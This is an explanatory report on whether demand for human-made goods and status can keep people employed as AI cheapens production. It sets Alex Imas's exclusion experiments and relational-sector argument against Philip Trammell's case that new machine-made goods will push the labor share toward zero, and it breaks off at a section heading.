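# Alex Imas on demand for human-made goods and status in an AI economy

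## The research on wanting what others cannot have

Alex Imas argues that if machines come to make almost everything, ordinary goods will become cheap and people will spend more on things whose value depends on a human having made or provided them. He expects this spending to keep many people in work, which matters because most households live on what they earn from work. Imas is a behavioral economist with a chair at Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, where he studies how people choose under uncertainty, how they learn and how they discriminate. He is also Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. He wrote that he joined to develop a research program on the economics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do).

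Part of that answer rests on a claim Imas began testing years earlier, that people want a thing more when others want it and cannot have it. The evidence is measured in willingness to pay, the most a person would give for a good. Someone who would buy a concert ticket at $40 but not at $41 has a willingness to pay of $40. People asked for this number outright have little reason to answer carefully, so experimenters use incentivized bidding, in which people bid real money under rules that make the true figure their best bid. In a common version, each person writes down a maximum, the experimenter draws a price at random, and everyone who wrote at least that much buys at the drawn price. The bid determines whether a person buys but doesn't affect the price. Someone who values a T-shirt at $6 but writes $4 misses a good purchase if the price is $5, and if she writes $8 she may have to pay $7.

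Moving from single purchases to whole economies requires two more terms. The labor share is the fraction of an economy's total income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a country earns $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, its labor share is 60 percent, which is about the figure the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave when he interviewed Imas. Income elasticity measures how strongly spending on a good responds to income. If a household's income rises by 10 percent and its spending on restaurant meals rises by 15 percent, its income elasticity for restaurant meals is 1.5. An elasticity above one means that the good takes a growing share of the budget as people get richer.

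### From mimetic desire to superiority-seeking

The idea that people measure their pleasures against other people's is much older than its use in economics. Hobbes saw competition for glory as one of the main causes of human conflict. Rousseau separated *amour de soi*, the care for one's own needs, from *amour-propre*, the need to stand above others, which he thought nothing could satisfy. The nearest forerunner is the literary scholar René Girard, who called desire mimetic, meaning that people want things because other people want them. Imas draws on all three in *What will be scarce?*, his essay on work after AI.

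Imas and Kristóf Madarász of the London School of Economics turned this into a formal model. An early draft, *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (2020), separates two easily confused motives. In mimetic desire, people value a thing more because others want it, whether or not those others have it, as when a listener likes a song more because everyone is playing it. In what the pair later named superiority-seeking, people value a thing more because others want it and have to go without, as when a collector likes a record more because other collectors failed to get a copy.

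The finished model is the work of Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published online in August 2023 and in print in 2024. For one object and two people, *i* and *j*, the value of the object to person *i* is

vᵢ + α × max(vⱼ − vᵢ, 0)

Here vᵢ is what the object is worth to *i* for its own sake, and vⱼ is what it would be worth to *j*. The "max" term is how much more *j* would enjoy the object than *i* does, or zero if *j* would enjoy it less. α, which is at least zero and below one, is the weight *i* gives to that unmet desire. At α = 0, *i* is the ordinary textbook consumer. In a larger group, the term is calculated for the person without the object whose desire for it most exceeds *i*'s.

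Suppose Ana's own taste for a T-shirt is worth $4, her α is 0.5, and each stranger in the room is equally likely to value the shirt at $10 or $2. If everyone can buy one, the shirt is worth $4 to her. If the seller bars one random stranger from buying, there is an even chance that this person values the shirt at $6 more than Ana does. The expected excess is $3, and Ana's α adds half of that to her value, so the shirt is worth $5.50 to her. If the seller bars two strangers, the chance that at least one of them values the shirt at $10 rises to three in four, and Ana's value rises to $6.25. With three barred, it is about $6.63.

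The increase comes entirely from the growing chance that the barred group includes somebody keener than Ana. If she already knew of one such person, a second would add nothing. Imas and Madarász concede that this assumption, which they made for simplicity, is extreme. They also work out a version in which the average excess desire of the others counts too. Their main predictions still hold in that version, though some hold only if the keenest person's desire keeps most of the weight.

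### Reluctant owners and choosy sellers

Owners tend to ask more for a thing than other people will pay for it, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. The usual explanation is loss aversion, which doesn't depend on anyone else wanting the thing. In this model, the effect arises because the owner enjoys another person's unmet desire for it. Suppose Ana owns the shirt and values it at $4, while Ben values it at $10. Without superiority-seeking, both would accept any price between $4 and $10, and a sale would create $6 of value. With α at 0.5, Ana also enjoys half of Ben's $6 of unmet desire while she keeps the shirt, so she will not sell for less than $7, and the gain from trade shrinks to $3. In general, the gain is (1 − α)(vⱼ − vᵢ). It vanishes as α approaches one, and well before that point even a small transaction cost will prevent the sale. Owners remain reluctant to sell when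 neither side knows the other's taste, because an owner can infer that anyone willing to pay her price must like the shirt a good deal, which gives her a reason to keep it.

The other prediction is that, in a large enough market, a monopolist increases its expected profit by turning away a buyer at random. This departs from the standard result that a monopolist who cannot tell buyers apart does best by posting one price and selling to everyone who will pay it. If the seller bars one of M buyers at random and leaves the price unchanged, it loses the profit expected from that buyer. But each remaining buyer now values the good a little more, which raises their chance of buying by some probability q, so the expected gain is (M − 1) × q × the price. The loss is fixed while the gain grows with the number of buyers, so the gain exceeds the loss once M is large enough.

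Imas and Madarász give an example with 18 buyers, each of whom has a one-in-three chance of valuing a good at $1 and otherwise no use for it. Selling to all comers at $1 brings in $6 on average. If the seller bars five people at random, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them would have valued the good at $1, so even a buyer with no taste for it will pay $0.87 × α to have what that person cannot. At α = 0.6 the seller can charge all 13 remaining buyers about 52 cents and take in $6.77. (A buyer who pays for something useless to her may seem absurd. The pair show that the general result also holds if the bonus requires some liking for the good.)

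Outside the laboratory, the prediction applies only when the seller has some market power. If barred buyers can get a perfect substitute elsewhere at the same price, nobody's desire goes unmet and the bonus disappears. Cheap resale weakens the bonus in the same way.

### Bids when others cannot buy

Imas and Madarász ran four experiments. In the simplest, 118 people from a university participant pool came to a laboratory in groups of four, six or eight. Each had earned $15 on an unrelated task and could spend it on a T-shirt that was made for the lab's experiments and hard to get elsewhere. Bidding followed the random-price rule, and there were enough shirts for every bidder. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a twelve-sided die and took away the bid sheet of anyone whose station number came up, until one person in a group of four, two in a group of six, or three in a group of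 eight had lost the chance to buy.

The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 when some people could not. The average bid rose by $1.69, or nearly half (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred). Mimetic desire alone cannot explain the rise, since the same number of people might want the shirt in both kinds of session. The sample was small, and some of the differences are not statistically significant when groups of one size are analyzed alone. Imas and Madarász also used these bids to estimate α at around 0.9, but they advise against relying heavily on the estimate because it assumes that bidders correctly guessed how much others liked the shirt.

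In the next experiment, 274 people took part in auctions where the highest sealed bid won a single shirt. The theory predicts no bonus when everyone may bid, because the winner is the person who wants the shirt most. When the die has removed some bidders, one of them may want it more than the winner does, which would create a bonus. Random barring raised the average bid by $0.78, a large increase given that the average across the whole study was only $1.41. Ordinary competition also raised bids, but removing two people from a group of six raised them roughly twice as much as adding two people to a group of four.

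Imas and Madarász estimated what a seller would earn by simulating 10,000 auctions for each case, based on the averages and spreads of the real bids.

| People in the group | Barred at random | Seller's expected revenue, everyone bids | Seller's expected revenue, some barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $1.70 | $4.04 |
| 6 | 2 | $3.03 | $4.14 |
| 8 | 3 | $3.84 | $4.68 |

A seller with four bidders would do better to exclude one than to find two more. In a further set of auctions, the experimenter excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and told everyone so. Ordinary theory predicts higher bids here than under random exclusion, because the keenest bidders remain. Superiority-seeking, if it is strong enough, predicts lower bids, and bids were lower. Expected revenue stayed close to its level with everyone bidding. The difference in bids between the two kinds of exclusion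 was statistically clear only in the groups of six.

The other two experiments ran online and used a print of a painting by one of the two economists. In one, 446 people each had $10 to bid with, and one in ten would have their choice carried out. Each was matched with three strangers and bid in three situations, where one, two or all three of the strangers would face a coin flip that might bar them from buying. Some participants learned that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their bids averaged $3.67 when one stranger faced a coin flip, and were 32 cents higher than that when two did and 68 cents higher when all three did. Others learned that the strangers wanted the print no more than they did, and their bids did not change significantly. For comparison, in a separate test with 183 people, owning the print raised the value people placed on it by 70 cents.

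When the strangers were keener, 51 percent of participants raised their bids as more people faced exclusion, 29 percent did not change them and 20 percent lowered them. The average increase therefore came entirely from about half the participants, and was partly offset by a minority who seem to have disliked exclusion.

In the last experiment, 100 people each made two bids on the print, one if all of them could buy it and one if only a random 60 could. The median bid rose from $4 to $6. A seller would have earned more from the 60 than from the 100 if each print cost at least $2 to supply, but not if it cost almost nothing to produce. Imas has since written that median willingness to pay "nearly doubles" in this experiment, but the published increase is 50 percent. "Nearly doubles" fits only the people who raised their bids, whose median went from $5 to $9.

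### Showing off, and scarcity as a sign of quality

Economists have two explanations for why exclusive things sell. Buyers may want to show off to others, or they may take scarcity as a sign of quality. The experiments provide good evidence against the quality explanation. A die roll or coin flip carries no information about a T-shirt, the auctions always had exactly one shirt, and the online participants bid on the same print in every situation, knowing that chance alone would decide who could buy. They also bid before the coin flips, so pleasure at having escaped exclusion cannot explain the higher bids.

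Anonymity helps rule out showing off as a motive, but the experiments differed in how anonymous they were. Imas writes in his essay that the subjects were anonymous, but in the T-shirt sessions people were excluded face to face. He and Madarász ran the online studies partly because concern for one's image might have affected bids in the lab. Online, the strangers never learned who had bought the print. A buyer could still hang it on a wall and boast to friends, but she could do that just as easily when nobody had been excluded, so boasting should not make her bid rise with the number of coins. There are few similar studies to check this one against, and *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), a later experiment on buying for show, describes relevant experiments as rare.

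The online participants saw three situations side by side that differed only in how many people might be shut out, so they may have guessed what the experimenter was looking for and bid accordingly. The group matched with less eager strangers saw the same three situations and did not raise its bids, which makes that explanation much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A larger uncertainty is how far the effect extends beyond the experiments. Participants bid a few dollars on novelties such as T-shirts and prints, and the experimenters told them exactly whom to compare themselves with. The model takes that comparison group as given, which Imas and Madarász list among its limitations. Outside a laboratory, people choose whom they compare themselves with, and nobody tells them how many others wanted a good and couldn't get it. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Danger of Resentment and Social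 Exclusion* (2023), Imas applies the idea much more widely, to anything from which a person can be excluded, from Prada handbags to entry into a country.

None of the four experiments dealt with AI or human makers. Every participant in a given study bid on the same object with the same origin, and only what happened to the other potential buyers changed. Imas and Graelin Mandel linked exclusivity to human work in a later experiment on art prints.

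## Imas's case that status and human contact will keep people in work

In *What will be scarce?*, published in April 2026, Imas takes the idea from T-shirts and prints to the whole economy. He calls a product a commodity when its value has nothing to do with who made it, as with a phone or a table. His relational sector consists of goods and services in which a human's involvement is part of what the buyer values, such as a tailored suit or a session with a therapist. His argument that this sector will keep people in work has six steps, and they differ a good deal in how well anyone has tested them:

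1. AI makes commodities cheap. Imas assumes this (he calls it "a big if") and asks what would follow.
2. Cheap commodities raise real incomes, because the same money buys more. This is arithmetic, provided people still have the money.
3. As people get richer, they shift their spending toward goods with a high income elasticity. Economists have plenty of data on this, though mostly for very broad sectors.
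4. Goods valued for status, exclusivity or human contact have a high income elasticity, because people never finish comparing themselves with others. This is an inference. The exclusion experiments are evidence that the motive exists, but they did not test whether it grows with income.
5. AI involvement weakens that value. Imas and Mandel found this for art prints, and extending it to nurses or teachers is an inference.
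6. Spending and jobs therefore move to the relational sector. This is the prediction of a model, and it holds only if the other steps do.

### How cheaper goods change a budget

Most people's preferences are what economists call nonhomothetic, meaning that the mix of things they buy changes as they get richer. A family whose income doubles doesn't buy twice as much bread, but it may eat out three times as often.

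Suppose a household spends $100 on commodities and human services, which both cost $1 a unit. AI then halves the price of commodities.

| | Commodities | Human services | Services' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 70 units for $70 | 30 units for $30 | 30% |
| Same purchases at the new prices | 70 units for $35 | 30 units for $30 | 46% |
| After spending the $35 saved | 84 units for $42 | 58 units for $58 | 58% |

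The rise from 30 to 46 percent is the price effect. The household buys what it bought before, but services take a larger share of the bill because everything else got cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The rise from 46 to 58 percent is the income effect. The household spends $28 of its spare $35 on services. With homothetic preferences, it would spread the $35 in the same proportions as the rest of its spending, and services would stay at 46 percent. The household ends up with more commodities than at the start, while spending much less on them.

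Either effect could instead reduce spending on human services. The price effect does so if the household is happy to replace a human tutor with a cheap AI tutor, and the income effect does so if the household most wants to spend its spare $35 on more gadgets.

Imas uses farming as his historical example. By his figures, about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, and people ate more of it but spent a smaller share of their income on it. Workers moved to factories and then to services. Economists call such movement between sectors structural change.

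### What the data on structural change cover

For the size of the income effect, Imas relies on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*. They used household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries since the Second World War. In their model, the ratio of spending on services to spending on commodities is

K × (pₛ/p_c)^(1−σ) × C^((1−σ)(εₛ−ε_c))

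Here K is a constant for tastes, pₛ and p_c are the two prices, and C is the household's standard of living. σ measures how readily people substitute between the two sectors, and each ε determines how demand for its sector responds to income. The price term gives the price effect, and the C term the income effect. If σ is 0.5 and the gap between the two ε's is 1, doubling the relative price of services multiplies the ratio by about 1.41, and so does doubling the standard of living.

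Under this formula, each doubling of living standards shifts spending by the same factor, however rich people already are. In older models, this income effect faded as incomes rose. Comin and colleagues chose a formula in which it doesn't fade because they saw no sign of fading in the data. Among rich countries between 1970 and 2005, the link between income and spending patterns was about as strong in the richer half of the observations as in the poorer half. That is good evidence for the incomes people have had so far, but an economy in which machines make nearly everything would lie far outside that range, and the continued shift in spending there is an assumption of the formula. Imas uses the same family of preferences in the technical note that accompanies his essay. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch and the main critic of the argument, objected in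 a comment on the essay that the note's model leaves out the invention of new goods.

In the June 2020 version of their paper, Comin and colleagues attribute over 73 percent of the movement of workers between sectors to income effects. Imas puts the figure at over 75 percent. More importantly, he applies it to the changes economists have observed, while Comin and colleagues apply theirs to the changes their model predicts within countries. The estimate also depends on the model. Comin and colleagues note that the economist Timo Boppart used a different one and found that supply and demand contributed about equally.

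All of this concerns agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include trucking and data processing, which most customers would happily buy from a machine. Comin and colleagues also found that income elasticities vary a lot within services, so we can't infer what will happen to the relational part from a rise in services as a whole.

Imas has two pieces of evidence that come closer. One is Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, which uses data on household spending. In Imas's account, Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labor to produce, so growth by itself raises the demand for labor. Hubmer also finds that other technological forces have pushed labor's share of income down. But a product can take a lot of labor without buyers caring whether people do the work. Strawberries,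 for example, take many pickers now, but demand for strawberries won't keep those pickers in work once robots can replace them.

The other is the US government's survey of consumer spending. According to Imas, the top fifth of households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in 2022 as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Because their ratios are above 4.3, these categories take a bigger share of rich households' budgets than of poor ones'. They are only a rough guide to the demand for human contact, since a restaurant bill also pays for the food and the rent.

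### Whether people can have enough status

Most of what is new in Imas's argument is the step about status, which also has the least data behind it. Imas reasons that people enjoy ordinary pleasures less as they consume more of them. In Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, a podcast interview, he said that a third ice cream cone makes him worse off. He argues that the desire for what others can't have doesn't fade in the same way, because the others keep getting richer too. When one of the hosts suggested that people would therefore always want more rank and admiration, Imas answered, "This is my conjecture." He told Patel in June 2026 that economists lack data on how demand for most things responds to prices and incomes, and called for "a Manhattan Project for data."

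He also points to billionaires, who can afford any machine-made pleasure but still buy handmade clothes, go to performances and spend hours arguing with strangers online. The clothes and performances employ people, but almost nobody is paid for the arguing, even though it reflects a taste for human company.

This reasoning also doesn't fully cover the jobs Imas has in mind. He thinks people can't get enough of exclusivity because it is comparative. But a patient doesn't value a kind nurse because other patients have to go without one. The patient values the contact itself, which is limited by the hours in a day and perhaps by how much company a person wants. Imas treats status and contact as parts of the same thing, and he may be right that demand for both rises with income. The experiments with Madarász bear only on exclusivity, though, while most of the workers Imas names provide contact.

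### Starbucks

Imas opens his essay with Starbucks, which sells a standardized product and has long had access to machines that could make it. In his telling, the company automated more and more of the work to protect thin margins, decided this was a mistake, and is now cutting back on automation and hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay in the cafés.

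When Lichtenberg (2026) covered the argument for *Fortune* in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, Starbucks referred him to an earlier statement that it uses AI where it helps staff with their craft and their connection to customers, and expands whatever works. Starbucks was also testing a service on ChatGPT to help customers discover drinks. So it has been adding people at the counter and AI elsewhere, which is compatible with Imas's view but isn't a general retreat from automation. Of the three improvements Niccol listed, only the handwritten note needs a person. The example would be stronger with a figure for how much more customers pay, or how much more often they come back, because of the barista.

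### The jobs Imas expects to last

Imas expects lasting work for nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, personal chefs, tailors, craft brewers, live performers and people in hospitality. He also expects work in jobs that barely exist yet, such as certifying that a human made something. He thinks monitoring AI systems and writing prompts for them are temporary jobs. Readers often object that not everyone can be an artist, and he answers that most of this work has nothing to do with art. He told Lichtenberg that performers and art were "kind of red herrings" and that people value baristas because they like dealing with other people.

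Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. The figure covers everyone in those sectors, including dishwashers and billing clerks whom customers never meet, so it doesn't measure how many workers customers would pay to keep. Imas acknowledged this limit when he told Patel that there is no data with which to say "Here are relational jobs, here are not."

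A job can be relational even if machines do most of it. Imas's example is a doctor, who spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Suppose AI takes over every task except telling the patient the diagnosis and offering support. If patients will pay more to have a person do that part, the job belongs to the relational sector. He thinks the jobs of doctors and teachers are now about half relational and will become more so, while a truck driver's job has no relational part that would remain after automation.

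The example explains how the occupation survives, but not how many doctors it would employ. A doctor who now spends two hours of an eight-hour day with patients could spend all eight with them once machines do the rest. One doctor could then provide as much contact as four do today, so all four would keep their jobs only if patients wanted four times as much contact.

Pay is uncertain too. Imas cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on what happens when a machine takes over part of a job. If it takes the easy tasks, as accounting software did for bookkeepers, the remaining work becomes more specialized, fewer people qualify and wages rise. If it takes the hard tasks, as inventory systems did for warehouse workers, more people can do the job and wages fall. Diagnosis is one of the hard parts of medicine, so if a machine takes it over and leaves doctors to explain and comfort,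 they may face competition from many people who never went to medical school.

Imas contrasts human workers with horses, which people stopped paying for once an engine provided the transport they wanted. His argument works only if a human "is not a horse", meaning that the product loses value when a machine replaces the person. He accepts that the argument fails if this loss is too small or occurs in too few jobs.

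### The limits Imas sets

Imas writes that labor's share of national income may well fall, and that land, energy and computing power may stay scarce and absorb a great deal of income. He also grants that a tailor or a teacher may work for a company whose owners take part of what the customer pays, so not all the money spent in the relational sector goes to wages.

A lower labor share need not mean lower total pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. An economy growing that fast doubles in about five years. If it grew from $100 to $200 while the labor share fell that far, total pay would rise from $60 to $90. But nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job in that scenario, so many people would earn nothing even if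 total pay rose.

In April, Imas claimed that demand for relational goods ensures that labor keeps a substantial share, which will not shrink to zero. By June his claim was more conditional. Talking with Patel and Trammell, he agreed that the labor share goes to zero if machines keep supplying new kinds of goods fast enough and the human sector doesn't.

He also limits the argument to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the move into relational work. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making commodities for richer ones, and cheap automated production could take away the income they would need to make the same move.

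Imas told Lichtenberg that whether the hopeful or the worrying outcome happens will depend partly on the speed of change. Even slow change can hurt workers. He told Patel that American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to automate operators' work. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay.

### Why demand might not collapse

In an earlier essay, Imas asked whether AI could make the economy shrink. The worry is that displaced workers will have no money to spend, while the machines' owners will already have everything they want. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 40 cents. If AI moves $100 of income from workers to owners, spending drops by $50. Firms that expect this drop produce less, which cuts incomes and spending again.

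Imas answered that this probably won't happen, because too much has to go wrong at once. Owners would have to run out of things they want to buy. Interest rates would have to hit a floor, since otherwise the owners' extra savings would push rates down and firms would borrow the money to invest. The central bank and the government would also both have to fail to make up the shortfall.

The relational sector is another reason to doubt a collapse. If owners who have enough machine-made goods still want status and human attention, they will keep spending, and some of that money will go back to workers as wages. In the example, spending would not fall if the owners spent $90 of their extra $100.

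This argument is stronger for total spending than for jobs. In the Empiricrafting interview, Imas imagined a company selling a single exclusive item inside a video game for an enormous sum. Such a sale sustains spending and shows why a rich person might never run out of things to want, but it employs almost nobody. The desire for status creates work only if buyers prefer exclusive things that people have made or provided. The case for jobs therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI involvement undermines exclusivity.

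### Imas's work since the essay

Imas neither uses nor withdraws the relational argument in his main project of late 2026, which he calls The Economics of Intelligence. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model how people and AI systems sort themselves into firms. Buyers in the model pay the same price for the same output whether people or machines produced it, so people, like the horses in Imas's June interview, have no value beyond what they produce.

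People can still keep their jobs there because a team of specialists with different skills can outperform an AI that beats each of them on average, and because people who are good at coordinating others can be worth employing even when they are poor at everything else. In one example with 14 people, all 14 stay employed when AI matches the average human, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 (one unit is the cost of running one copy of the AI). In other cases, human firms disappear abruptly once firms made up only of AI can produce more cheaply.

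Imas and colleagues assume each person has a fixed fallback, the amount he or she can get without working for any of these firms. A relational job would be one such fallback. If it paid well, people pushed out of ordinary firms would have a good alternative, but the model takes the fallback's value as given, so it doesn't show whether relational jobs would pay well.

The new work bears on whether cheaper goods will raise real incomes. In his summary of the project, Imas writes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment. Most people who would have to buy relational services live on wages. If their pay falls faster than prices, they will have less to spend on tutors and restaurant meals, and the sector will depend more on the owners of capital or on government transfers. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for managing the disruption.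 A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title recommends a negative income tax, under which the government tops up low incomes.

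## Trammell's case that new machine-made goods will win out

Some goods, such as a concert by human performers, by their nature require a human provider. In his March 2026 essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls these goods human-intrinsic and asks whether demand for them could keep the labor share high once machines can do everything people can. He thinks it probably can't, and that the share will eventually approach zero, though he takes no position on whether wages will rise or fall. He begins with the case that it could, which he thinks standard economic models underrate.

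### How a mild taste for human work could be enough

Suppose people get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and from human work, L, according to

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

People never get more than 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, however many they have. Human work adds at most 1 unit, and people could live well without it. K grows as machines multiply, but L stays at 1 because the number of workers per person doesn't grow.

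Relative prices depend on how much buyers value one more unit of each thing. One more unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^−K to them, and one more unit of human work is worth e^−1, or about 0.37. Multiplying each value by the quantity bought gives the split of spending.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Satisfaction they provide | Value of one more unit | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 3.68 | 9% |
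| 5 | 9.93 | 0.07 | 52% |
| 10 | 9.9995 | 0.0005 | 99% |

At K = 5, machine-made goods account for 94 percent of people's satisfaction but less than half of their spending. People already get nearly all the satisfaction these goods can provide, so another one is worth little, and the price falls faster than the quantity grows. Any upper limit on the satisfaction from machine-made goods, not just 10, eventually produces this result.

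Human work is also a luxury in this example. At the K = 5 prices, someone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys none of it, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it. That fits the pattern Imas sees in rich households' spending. Trammell finds the reasoning plausible for the goods we know. Anyone who has a warehouse full of cars, clothes and food and likes concerts even a little would choose one ticket over a second full warehouse.

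### New goods keep raising the ceiling

Trammell's main objection is that new inventions keep raising the limit on how much people want to spend on machine-made goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the argument above. They predict that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want, but that a song will always take a singer, so nearly all spending will end up going to singers. After a thousand years of growth, almost no spending goes to singers. People would indeed have tired of horses, but inventors came up with cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

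Trammell therefore replaces the fixed 10 with N, which rises as people or machines invent new goods:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

If N stays at 10, this is the same as the earlier example, except that machine-made goods are counted in units a tenth of the size. If N grows in step with K, the labor share collapses.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labor share if N stays at 10 | Labor share if N grows in step with K |
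|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

But invention can't lag far behind the growth of K. If K rises a hundredfold from 10 while N rises only tenfold, the labor share is 89 percent. The formula doesn't determine how fast N will grow, and for that Trammell relies mostly on history.

Trammell uses soda as one example. Original Coke's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today as companies brought out hundreds of other drinks. If 7Up had been the only alternative and factories had made ever more of it, people would have tired of it and Coke would have taken a growing share of spending on soda. Hubmer found that labor's share fell even though richer households favor labor-intensive goods, and Trammell reads this as another case of new uses for capital winning out.

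Labor has been the main exception to this pattern. Nobody found good substitutes for hairdressers, nurses or teachers, and Trammell thinks this is because human minds and hands have been far more capable than anything else available. Once machines match them, human work will stand out only because a human did it, and he doubts that this will protect workers any better than Coke was protected by being the original. He admits he could be wrong, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs play it, and perhaps no amount of money could produce entertainment they would prefer to Lionel Messi.

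The soda comparison seems weaker to me than the Mongolian one would be if this report covered only performers. A patient who replaces a nurse with a machine gives up another person's care, which is a different kind of loss from the flavor a drinker gives up by switching brands.

 There is no long record of people making that exchange, because until recently nobody could offer it.

Computing shows that the outcome can go either way. Patel cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that computing's share of the economy has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold. Each extra transistor was worth less than the one before. Then AI gave chips a new use, and by Patel's account, renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier.

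Imas concedes more on this point than on any other. He told Patel that labor's share goes to zero if machine-made varieties multiply fast enough and human ones don't. The second condition may not be met, since people may invent new kinds of performance or care. Trammell accepts this but points out that human ability limits these inventions, while superintelligent machines could make a practically unlimited range of things.

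### Scarce goods, contests and savers

Even if invention stopped, human work would compete with other things that stay scarce as machines multiply, such as minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets and patented products. Trammell notes that mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent. Any of these scarce goods could in principle come to dominate the economy, and human performance doesn't start with the largest share.

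Other goods keep their value because people use them against each other. If both sides in a lawsuit double their use of AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but either would lose ground by cutting back. In the simplest case, doubling the supply of such a good halves its price, so total spending on it stays the same. That would keep the labor share below 100 percent but wouldn't push it to zero. Litigation may lower the labor share less than the simplest case implies, because once both sides have made every useful argument, the outcome depends on the evidence and further spending is wasted. War may lower it more, because if the larger force almost always wins, each side has reason to keep adding machines, and military spending could take an ever larger share of the economy.

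Some people also always want more capital. Trammell gives the example of a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and can turn capital into happy artificial minds. Others might want to buy more years of life. These people save more, so their share of wealth grows. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 5 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. After a century, the first person owns about 95 percent of their combined wealth, and the pair's spending mostly reflects that person's tastes.

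Imas answered in the conversation with Patel that industrialists have historically wanted admiration, built libraries and eventually died. He added that returns fall as capital becomes plentiful, which gives the rich less reason to invest and more reason to consume. Trammell agreed that the price of robots could fall faster than their number grows. But a lower return would do little to discourage someone who wants capital for its own sake, and Imas accepted that such a person would behave as Patel feared. When Patel suggested that a few such people might be enough, Imas said, "I have nothing to say about that." Heirs and foundations have broken up large fortunes in the past. The argument holds only if that stops, either because owners live much longer or because they find a way to bind their successors.

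### The time it takes to enjoy a human service

Most of the jobs on Imas's list take up the customer's time as well as the worker's. Trammell shows why this matters with another formula:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human-provided services, and N is the quality of what machines offer. Time with a human provider is worth 1, and time with machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^−K). If N is 2 and K is 0.5, machine time is worth 0.79, so people would spend all their time on human services. When K reaches 1, machine time is worth 1.26, and they would refuse human services even for free. Trammell compares this to riders who prefer a driverless Waymo and wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Appetite and space at home are limited in the same way as time, so a human-cooked dinner takes the place of a better machine-cooked one.

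The sudden switch from all to nothing comes from assuming that the hundredth hour with another person is worth as much as the first. If people value their first few hours of company each week far more than the rest, they will keep those hours unless machines offer something better than even the best of them. A customer can also spend an hour on something that took many hours of work, such as Trammell's example of a song that took a musician years to write. So the argument implies a limit on how much human contact people will buy, but it doesn't show that the amount will fall to zero.

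### Performers, billionaires and therapists

In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell wrote that people are far richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend close to nothing on human performers. Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison because he has in mind teaching, care and hospitality. Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen a great deal and could keep rising. This concession weakens the Mongolian example considerably. It doesn't establish Imas's view, though, because any rise happened while only people could do the work, and nobody knows how much of the spending was for the human part.

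They also disagreed about how well the spending of rich people today predicts what the middle class will buy in the future. Imas had pointed to billionaires who buy handmade clothes and art. Trammell answered that the spending of a very rich person in medieval England would be a poor guide to how an American earning $40,000 spends money in 2026, because so many new goods have appeared since. Imas replied that the medieval rich had no cheap machine-made alternatives, whereas billionaires have plenty and still choose the human version. Trammell responded that they may do so only because nobody has yet invented the things they would like better. Trammell's argument is stronger. Billionaires' habits show that the machine-made goods of 2026 haven't replaced human-made ones for people who can afford both, but they are weak evidence about goods that don't exist yet.

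The third disagreement is about whether the taste for human providers will last. Some people expect patients to get used to AI therapists and come to prefer them. Imas gave Patel an evolutionary reason to doubt this, though he stressed that he wasn't making a prediction. He said people who recoil from handing their social lives to AI are more likely to find partners and have children, so natural selection may strengthen the preference for other humans. Patel said this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Trammell added that slower reproduction might not matter if people could live forever, and that who saves the most will matter more than who prefers a human therapist.

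Selection also works over many generations, too slowly to help a therapist who loses patients in the next twenty years. And wanting a human partner is different from wanting to pay a human professional. Someone with a rich family life could still be happy to discuss a phobia with a machine.

### Whether status needs workers

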